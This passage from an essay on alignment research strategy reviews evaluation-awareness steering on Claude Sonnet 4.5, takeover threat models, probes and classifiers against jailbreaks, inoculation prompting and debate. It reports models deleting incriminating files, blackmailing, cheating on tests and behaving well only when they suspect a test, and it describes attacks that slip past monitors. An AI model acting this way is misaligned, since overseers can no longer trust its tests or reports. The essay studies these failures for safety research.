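### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The other case is a success. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. According to the model's safety report, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while the earlier Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test, so it might have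 behaved well only because it thought somebody was watching.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. They gave the model two short texts, one saying that it was undergoing testing and one saying that it was having a conversation with a user. They recorded its activity at the end of each, and subtracted one from the other:

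v = a(test) − a(conversation).

The resulting direction, v, roughly stands for "this is a test". They then subtracted cv from the model's activity h at every word of a scenario, where c sets the strength of the change. They tried four directions made this way from pairs of texts and ten taken from sparse autoencoder features.

All 14 steering interventions made Sonnet 4.5 talk less about tests. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8–9% of scenarios, and most were 1–5% or zero. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when the researchers steered it away from the idea of a test. Steering with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour, so not every disturbance of that size has this effect.

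Google DeepMind concludes that Anthropic's ability to evaluate the model had broken and that interpretability researchers fixed it. It puts Sonnet 4.5's real rate of misbehaviour at roughly 8%. This goes further than the data support, because the 8–9% comes from the most effective of 14 steering directions, on the set of scenarios that responded most. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, or one to a few cases. On scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic claims only that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of tests. It couldn't rule out that some directions mixed up the idea of a test with ideas about right and wrong, or that steering had simply made the model reason less well. The experiment does show that it wasn't safe to take the original 0% at face value, which is useful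 to know before a release.

Nanda concludes that a crude subtraction worked while ambitious reverse-engineering was basically useless. This is fair about the subtraction but too harsh on autoencoders, which came out of the ambitious programme. In a follow-up with longer conversations, two directions stood out because they increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of texts, and the other was an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic had also used autoencoders to find that this feature became more active on such scenarios during training.

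The project didn't follow Google DeepMind's recipe either. By Google DeepMind's own account, it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a final result, but not very helpful before then. Another project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced anything. Google DeepMind thinks his team can work this way because it has good judgement and early access to new models that few people have examined. So the case supports working on real, current models more strongly than it supports the two-week limit.

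The experiment also shows some of the work that remains after an idea succeeds. The researchers had to set the steering strength by hand, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the model produce nonsense. The longer conversations needed a different setting from the short scenarios. Anthropic says it needs more systematic ways of choosing the strength.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted from its long-term programme of full understanding to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have actually misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and the causes need investigating. Another is that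 newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This complicates the advice to start with simple methods, because one of the simplest, reading a model's written reasoning, solved the Gemini puzzle but reveals less about newer models.

### Being ready in time

Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), applies similar thinking to whole risks. The researchers think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which a lab could put in place quickly if it had to, and they concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already build models.

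For each risk, they think a lab can either start research and develop protections now or defer work on it until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would cause it. They would act now on risks that could follow from foreseeable improvements, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or has ideas its human overseers can't easily follow. They would defer work on risks that depend on capabilities not yet in sight, such as models that edit their own weights (the numbers set by training). By the time such a capability is near, the worry may have proved unfounded, or researchers may know enough to design a better protection.

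Deferring is safe only if there is enough warning. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow. But they think AI could greatly speed up AI research, so progress could still be fast in calendar time. Their plan therefore depends on safety research speeding up too. Otherwise, a risk could go from speculative to real before anyone has finished developing a protection against it.

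Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the big labs whom Google DeepMind credits with making similar arguments earlier, begins by imagining a company that is about to build AI that could transform the economy. The company fears that a less careful rival will go ahead if it holds back, and it has a year or two to make things go well. The obvious plan is to train a model on huge amounts of text and then reward it for answers that people like. But people might not notice when an answer is manipulative, or the model might behave well only until it has real power. The company would therefore use other AI systems to help check answers, and test whether the model takes fake opportunities to seize power.

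Shlegeris then asks how a research project would improve that plan. A technique that the company could use immediately does well on this question, as does a realistic demonstration of a dangerous behaviour, on which researchers could try many low-effort fixes. He put interpretability among the ideas that would be wonderful if they worked. When Bing's chatbot was new, he knew of no case in which interpretability research had produced a technique ready for use. The Sonnet 4.5 audit now looks like such a case.

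He isn't sure that planning this way helps much. He guessed that it had made a year of his research perhaps twice as good, but possibly no better than if he had simply done good science. He also later regretted presenting the plan so calmly, since he thought a company that followed it would still run a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover. Even if a company has every method ready in time, it may not have enough protection.

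### Whether chasing metrics crowds out understanding

A critic writing in 2026 called pragmatic interpretability a trap. Research on a model's insides can aim to understand the model or to improve some measure of safety, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Pragmatic researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's insides, yet they have to compete on the measure with people who skip that work. The critic expects that improving the measure will eventually become the only kind of progress that counts, and that only projects that beat simple methods will survive, regardless of what people learned from them.

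The critic's example is a technique that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of the activity led to a description, and that the description may include things that aren't there. The technique therefore explains little about the model, and a lab that used it to watch for deception might be relying on a made-up description. The critic wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

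Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Correctly predicting the effect of a change to the prompt can also count as evidence of understanding. The team kept autoencoders for discovery after other methods beat them at detection, which suggests that using such measures needn't push out all other work.

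But the team also wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, and the criticism is stronger here. If a line of research would be useful only when nearly complete, it will fail every test before then, even if it is on the right track. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that the ambitious programme is still making progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute. Another critic, in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, points out that full understanding might bring guarantees, such as certainty that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and sees no comparable benefit from pragmatic interpretability.

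How much that matters depends partly on how bad the situation is. In the comments on Google DeepMind's essay, Rohin Shah, who led the writing of the company's safety plan, argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thinks success in complex situations tends to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which modest improvements matter most in the middle. On such a curve, an improvement that raises a 50% chance of success to 73% would raise a 1% chance to only 2.7%. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain therefore has more reason to gamble on a breakthrough.

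Google DeepMind's team still supports ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and it accepts that undirected science may produce the most important insights. Its members disagree about how much of this work there should be, but they think the next researcher should probably be pragmatic, because too many people already prefer curiosity-driven work. When they made this argument in December 2025, they admitted that they found it hard to tell whether ambitious work was really overcrowded. Anthropic's team has since shifted towards pragmatic work as well, which weakens the case for moving one more person.

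## The case for slow foundational work ahead of both

Supporters of cheap demonstrations and of usable methods both learn mainly from experiments on existing models. Some researchers think this steers both groups towards problems that are easy today and away from those that will matter for much stronger systems. They would put foundational work first, which means finding the concepts, definitions and theory needed to say what a safe system is and when a method will fail.

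### How a field drifts towards easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Part of his explanation applies even if every researcher is diligent and honest. Suppose a newcomer, Alice, spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another newcomer, Bob, spends the same months on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. He gets some toy results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because the results are easy to see and their importance is very hard to measure.

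Attrition can reshape a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second give up. After three years, about 13 people still work on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. Easy problems then take up 85% of the field, though nobody decided they were more important.

Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones. One reviewer of the essay thinks they often are, and that much of what Wentworth complains about is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. So the argument shows only that a topic's popularity is weak evidence of its importance. To show that the field is working on the wrong problems, critics also have to say what will change as models get stronger.

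### Why stronger models might be different

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which founded the field of alignment more than 20 years ago. He expects a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to almost everything, while its alignment does not. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to have children, and humans went on to invent birth control. Soares asks whether other researchers' plans would still work after that point. In response to a plan to train models to be truthful, he says that nobody knows how to keep such a system pursuing even a much simpler goal, like making diamonds.

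Tools for reading a model's internal activity could fail at the same point. Soares imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode vision quite well, but once one species invents language and abstract mathematics, the scans no longer explain much. He wants more interpretability research but thinks the field's targets are too low to solve this problem.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, has a similar worry but is less certain. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he points out that labs have gathered their evidence from models whose work people can still mostly check. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength, he says, learns bad habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. People who supervise a model much cleverer than themselves may be like the weak opponent.

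Irving also thinks that trial and error suits capabilities better than alignment. If a mistake leaves a model weak, the lab's staff eventually notice and fix it, losing a generation or so of progress. But if a mistake leaves a superintelligent model misaligned, they could lose control of it for good. Suppose, as Irving does, that each kind of mistake has a 20% chance of happening in each generation of models. Over five generations, the chance of making a given kind at least once would be 67%.

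### Serial and parallel work

Soares has a separate argument for starting foundational work early. He divides research into parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity without spending several years rebuilding the relevant ideas. The work can take even longer if a field settles on slightly wrong concepts, because it may need a new generation of researchers to see past them.

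If both kinds of work can go on at the same time, the total time needed is roughly

T = max(S, P/n),

where S is the number of years of serial work, P is the number of researcher-years of parallel work, and n is the number of researchers. In Soares's toy example, the serial work takes 25 years, and there are 900 researcher-years of parallel work. A hundred researchers would finish the parallel work in nine years, and 200 would finish it in four and a half, but either way the field needs 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. A project that did all 900 researcher-years of parallel work at a stroke, but brought AGI two years closer, would leave the field a year short.

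This is a reason for funders to pay for serial work first, even if they think parallel work is equally necessary. Money that arrives in five years can still fund a great deal of parallel work, with better models to study by then, but it can't make up for five years in which nobody was thinking about the concepts.

Money can buy more attempts at serial work. If each of ten theorists has an independent 10% chance of finding the right concepts within five years, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, but it could still take five years. If the field needs three such advances, each building on the last, it may need 15 years however many people it employs.

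The argument is much weaker if AGI is close. If the serial work takes 25 years and AGI is three years away, starting today won't help unless somebody can delay AGI. Soares himself thinks agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, deserves far more effort than it gets, but he is too pessimistic about it to want the field to put all its effort there.

### What the newer organisations are buying

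The newer theory-led organisations are betting that the part of the work that must be done in sequence is short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. He hopes the missing mathematics is shallow enough for strong theorists to find the right definitions without decades of preparation. He thinks they could make progress on some questions in six months or a year, because so few people have worked on them.

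Resolution wants what it calls higher confidence: good reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can control the conditions. Some of these reasons would come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Others would come from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes safe enough if there is enough training. Roughly, such a proof would show that

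P(unsafe behaviour) ≤ δ whenever n ≥ N,

where δ is a tolerably low probability, n is the amount of training, and N is some threshold. Theorists have proved results like this for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Even then, a proof that N exists may not say how large it is, and a lab can't use a guarantee that requires more data than it could ever collect.

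Resolution knows of no single approach that is very likely to work, so it is funding several and hopes that partial successes will fit together. For example, a theorist might prove that honesty is the winning strategy in a debate between two AI systems. The proof would be useless if training never led the systems to that strategy, and whether it would is a question for learning theory. The need to combine such results is one reason for putting everyone in one large organisation, since groups that share ideas only every six months would have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrived. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that it was approaching 30 after a couple of months.

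Resolution also plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do research, partly because they can check proofs more easily than most other work. Soares imagined a researcher alone on a mountain for several years. Resolution is trying to replace some of those years with close collaboration and computing power, but nobody has yet shown that this works for new concepts.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) takes modern cryptography as its model. Codemakers used to invent a cipher, wait for somebody to break it, and patch it. Then researchers defined precisely what makes a cipher secure and invented methods that meet the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Two of RESI's three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers, and the third, Adam Tauman Kalai, came from OpenAI's safety staff. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which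 convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

RESI aims to produce precise definitions of safety, proofs of what is and isn't possible, and mechanisms with guarantees. It also aims to determine whether those guarantees survive when people combine safe parts into a larger system. It plans to test promising designs in real systems, but these demonstrations would come only once there is a definition for them to meet.

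The comparison with cryptography has limits. Cryptographers can choose a design that makes a proof possible, whereas a neural network's workings emerge from training. Harm is also much harder to define than what a codebreaker must not learn. RESI may avoid part of this difficulty, because some directions it is considering, such as verification, may not require understanding the inside of a model. It had not settled on its research topics when it described these plans. RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough, but gives no evidence for this by saying so. Its better answer is that definitions and impossibility results can help with current systems before the whole theory is finished.

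### Whether the field discourages ambition

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun wished that the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious and complained that job and funding incentives discourage this. Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious projects that failed, including some that others considered hopeless from the start.

Buck Shlegeris replied that it was hard to agree without knowing which projects Braun meant. He was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, given what anyone could have known beforehand. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes its reputation for unusually abstract theory. Shlegeris thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious mood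 had made the research worse. He wished researchers had become pragmatic sooner, or had been much more careful when claiming progress towards ambitious goals. He couldn't think of any ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more.

Braun expects more from ambitious work, and listed deep learning theory, agent foundations and some interpretability as good bets. But Braun wouldn't count applying sparse autoencoders to a new problem, or improving them slightly, as ambitious. Some of the interpretability work that disappointed people was of this kind, so its failure is weak evidence against the work Braun wants more of.

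They agreed that jobs discourage ambition, since AI companies push their staff towards whatever is important at the moment, but Shlegeris didn't think funding did. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker commented that about $40 million in grants had gone over the past year to people using mathematical methods to make safety more certain. The grant to Resolution is four times that total. Money therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than Braun suggested, although *Returning to ARC*, written by the person coming back to lead the organization, still argues that the safety community undervalues this type of work. Another commenter thought the problem was judging proposals, because only a few dozen people can seriously assess the most ambitious ones, and they tend to prefer their own directions.

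### Telling progress from its absence

Foundational work gives those few dozen people little feedback. Someone who has spent five years on new concepts may be close to a breakthrough or may have been wrong since the first month. MIRI now says that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. Even after twenty years of work, it is unclear whether its approach was wrong or a small group needed longer, and a funder would have had the same difficulty after five. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thinks many people took MIRI's defeat to mean that all such work was doomed.

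The history of AI also counts against theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects to ARC's mathematical research, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably go the same way.

Defenders of foundational work can reply that feedback is useful only if it concerns the right question. Bob gets plenty of feedback, which keeps him working on a problem that may not matter. Practical researchers also get less feedback as their work becomes more realistic. When Braun's team switched from toy models to real ones, experiments that had taken less than an hour took more than three hours, and the results became harder to interpret.

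Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* goes further and claims that theory offers more ways to check progress than trying to raise a score does. Other people can check whether a proof is correct. But a correct proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions fit real models or that the definition of safety was a good one. Resolution admits that its proofs will concern toy models and wants to test them with experiments as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues including Irving, warns that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to check, so automating it could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments. Choosing definitions looks like one of those tasks.

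Theory can also make progress by finding obstacles. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe this. Irving says that the problem is easy to describe mathematically, that it could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones, and that nobody has a good solution. Theorists can now test new proposals against this foundational problem, which was found through a fairly simple experiment.

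A funder could also judge a theory by whether it explains something odd about today's models. In subliminal learning, a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. Irving wants a simple mathematical model of training that would reproduce effects like this. If the mathematical model could predict when a trait will pass from one AI model to another, an experiment could prove it wrong within weeks. The more open-ended conceptual work that Soares has in mind may not be testable in this way for years, so a funder would have to judge it mainly by the researcher's past work.

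## Which alignment demonstrations became methods in use

Some alignment demonstrations are old enough to judge whether they became usable methods. At least five ideas from safety research have been used in models available to the public. A sixth, debate, dates from 2018 and may not have been used in one yet.

| Method | First experiment | First known use | Time between | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
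| Learning from human preferences | 2017, video games and simulated robots | January 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT | 4½ years | People judged written answers instead of video clips |
| Probes | 2016, as a tool for studying networks | By January 2026, Google's Gemini | About 9 years | A new design for very long inputs, and a second check on doubtful cases |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Published January 2025, after a costly prototype | Probably May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | About 4 months | Fewer refusals and lower running costs |
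| Inoculation prompting | October 2025, fixed training examples | By the end of 2025, Anthropic | Under 3 months | A move to reinforcement learning |
| Removing dangerous training data | August 2025, a model with 6.9 billion parameters | By October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | At most 14 months | A much more capable model, and a filter for hacking material |
| Debate | 2018, images of handwritten digits | Unclear | Over 8 years so far | Debaters that argue in words, and a reliable judge |

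Labs don't always announce what they use, so some of these gaps may really be shorter.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. This works well in a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a score for "do a good backflip". A person could give the rewards instead, but that would take hundreds or thousands of hours.

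Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a cheaper way. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program then trains on the reward model's scores. If r(A) is the total score of clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

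P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match what people chose.

The researchers tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real scores from the program. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the real score. The games needed 5,500 comparisons. The program learned something in most of them, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

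An Atari run in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. Those figures exclude the researchers' pay, but they are still very low for an experiment that led to a standard way of training chatbots. The researchers also had a practical aim. They wanted to make human feedback affordable for the best systems of the day, and estimated that they had cut the amount needed by a factor of about 1,000. The experiment's success therefore also gives some support to people who want to aim at usable methods.

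In 2020, OpenAI used the approach to train models to summarise text. It then used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general, with about 40 contractors writing sample answers and ranking the model's answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022. That November, it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

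Part of the four and a half years was spent waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way. GPT-3 came out only in 2020, and more money for Atari experiments wouldn't have made it arrive sooner. Customers also liked what the method produced, which isn't true of many safety methods, so capability spillover helped bring this safety idea into use. A safety idea that only adds cost can't count on the same demand.

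The small experiments also revealed a weakness that matters for much larger models. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so a rally could go on forever. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped, but language model developers still struggle with systems that exploit flaws in their feedback.

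### Probes in Gemini

Probes took about twice as long to come into use. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a network holds at each layer, and only later used them for monitoring. By 2025, some probes could reportedly detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took at Google DeepMind to turn such results into a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks.

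An ordinary linear probe looked promising on short prompts, where it missed 14% of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% when the researchers asked it to judge each prompt. On very long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the probe missed 99% of attacks.

The reason is simple. The probe gives every token a score and takes the average,

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's internal activity at token j, and w is the set of weights that the probe has learned. If 900 tokens out of 900,000 are about an attack, they make up a thousandth of the average, and the harmless rest drowns them out.

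One fix is to keep a running average and use its highest value. A probe that did this missed under 2% of the long attacks. But a long prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger by mistake. It flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

The team chose a design that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, gives more weight to the tokens in each window that seem most relevant, and uses the highest-scoring window. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Training an existing design directly on long prompts worked about equally well but took 22 times as much compute.

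The chosen probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At the imaginary lab with ten million conversations a day, that would mean 70,000 false alarms a day, seven times the number its reviewers already couldn't get through. To address this, Google DeepMind has the probe decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

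These findings fed into probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Kramár and six colleagues thank 15 more people on the Google team that put probes into the product. That is a small group for a big company, but fitting a linear probe takes far fewer people.

The short-prompt results showed no sign of the problem, which people who want to start from real systems can cite in their favor. But a few hundred long prompts would have revealed a 99% miss rate without a product. Steinhardt's advice to test early whatever is most likely to fail would therefore have worked here too, though fixing the problem took much more work than finding it.

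The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over a conversation and 42% of those that another AI model had disguised as part of a story. And it is designed to detect malicious users, whereas the imaginary probe was meant to detect a model hiding something. A probe for deception is harder to test, because people can usually recognise a request for help with hacking but may not know when a model is being deceptive.

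### A method built for use

Anthropic designed the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) to block universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons. To be practical, the defence also needed reasonable cost and delay, few refusals of harmless requests, and rules that were easy to update. The "constitution" is a list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes thousands of examples of each kind, and the researchers use them to train one classifier that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as it appears.

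Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. But the team could still test it. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, for prizes of up to $15,000, and nobody found a single jailbreak that would get all ten forbidden questions answered. The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers, in software that let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged a response.

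A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial in February 2025, nobody got past all eight questions for the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced stricter safeguards in May 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's plan for these safeguards includes real-time classifiers, so the method probably first went into use that month.

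Development continued, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
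| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second version was safer but used too much compute, and most of the later work went into reducing that overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final version. The reduction from 23.7% took about a year, and the latest paper has 29 authors.

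The drop in compute is large and easy to measure, but the evidence that the last version is harder to break than the one before it is weak. If both were equally easy to break, attackers would have found 1.7 serious breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also say that experts outside the prize scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The refusal rate of the last version comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which a system classifies real conversations but its output doesn't normally affect users.

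This is the strongest case for aiming at a usable method from the start, because the requirements on cost and refusals shaped each redesign. But the last big saving, a factor of eight, came from adding a probe, and Anthropic might not have had that option if researchers hadn't already studied probes out of scientific interest. As with Gemini, the probe only selects conversations for a closer check. It sent 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the full system refused 0.05%.

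### Inoculation prompting

Training examples often teach a model both something useful and something harmful. For instance, code that passes its tests by cheating can teach a model to program and to cheat. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to behave badly, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. If the method works, the model learns to cheat only when asked to.

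Two teams published the idea in October 2025. In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

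The next experiment dealt with emergent misalignment, which is closer to a real danger. This is when a model that learns a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this in three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow task.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same technique in four other settings, mostly on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When one model was trained entirely on cheating code, a good inoculation prompt made it cheat less afterwards, and it wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The wording could matter a great deal. In a test of whether a model agrees with users who are wrong, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same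 sentence beginning with "Respond". In most settings, the best prompts were those that made the untrained model misbehave, so developers can choose a prompt by comparing candidates on that model before training.

These experiments used fixed sets of examples, and Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, citing a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic therefore adopted the method less than three months after the October papers, and possibly before them, since some of Wichers's co-authors work there.

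This was so fast because the method takes only a sentence or two in the training data and doesn't make the model more expensive to run. A lab can try it in its next training run and drop it if it doesn't help. When a method takes this little work to develop, there is almost no difference between a demonstration and a usable method.

But quick adoption leaves little time to find faults. Dubiński and colleagues trained inoculated models that passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but misbehaved when given prompts that looked like the ones from training. Even an innocent prompt, or one with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehaviour if its form was similar. The effect was weaker but still present when the training was more like Anthropic's, with answers written by the model itself or examples that included its reasoning. These experiments were small and artificial, and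 they didn't test Anthropic's own models. The researchers think the technique may still be worth using, as long as developers know that a clean result on the usual tests can be misleading.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. This is especially attractive for open-weight models. A company can put a classifier in front of a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the classifier out.

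*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering training data makes models tamper-resistant, meaning that it is hard to train dangerous abilities back into them. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model had no filter. For another, a strict filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. The researchers also tried weaker filters, and combined filtering with safeguards added after training. The strictest filter combined with two added safeguards resisted tampering best.

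Unlike the card-game experiment, this demonstration wasn't cheap, because the researchers had to train each model from scratch. For a company that is training a new model anyway, the only added cost is the filter, though the filter may also remove some useful knowledge by mistake.

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. Moonshot published the weights in November.

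So filtering is in use, but it hasn't made the model bad at hacking. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better in fields where the danger comes from specific facts that a model can't easily infer.

### Debate is still waiting

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge, to help people supervise them on questions that people can't answer themselves. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so systems trained to win will learn to tell the truth.

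"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could see only six pixels of an image. Two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%. The experiment was purely a demonstration, since reading digits doesn't require a debate.

There was also a theoretical reason for optimism about debate. Suppose someone claims to have a winning strategy in a game that lasts 30 moves, with ten options at each move. Checking every line of play would mean checking 10^30 lines. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply that looks most damaging, the first side answers it, and so on, so the judge has to follow only one line of 30 moves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that long enough debates can settle every problem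 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time.

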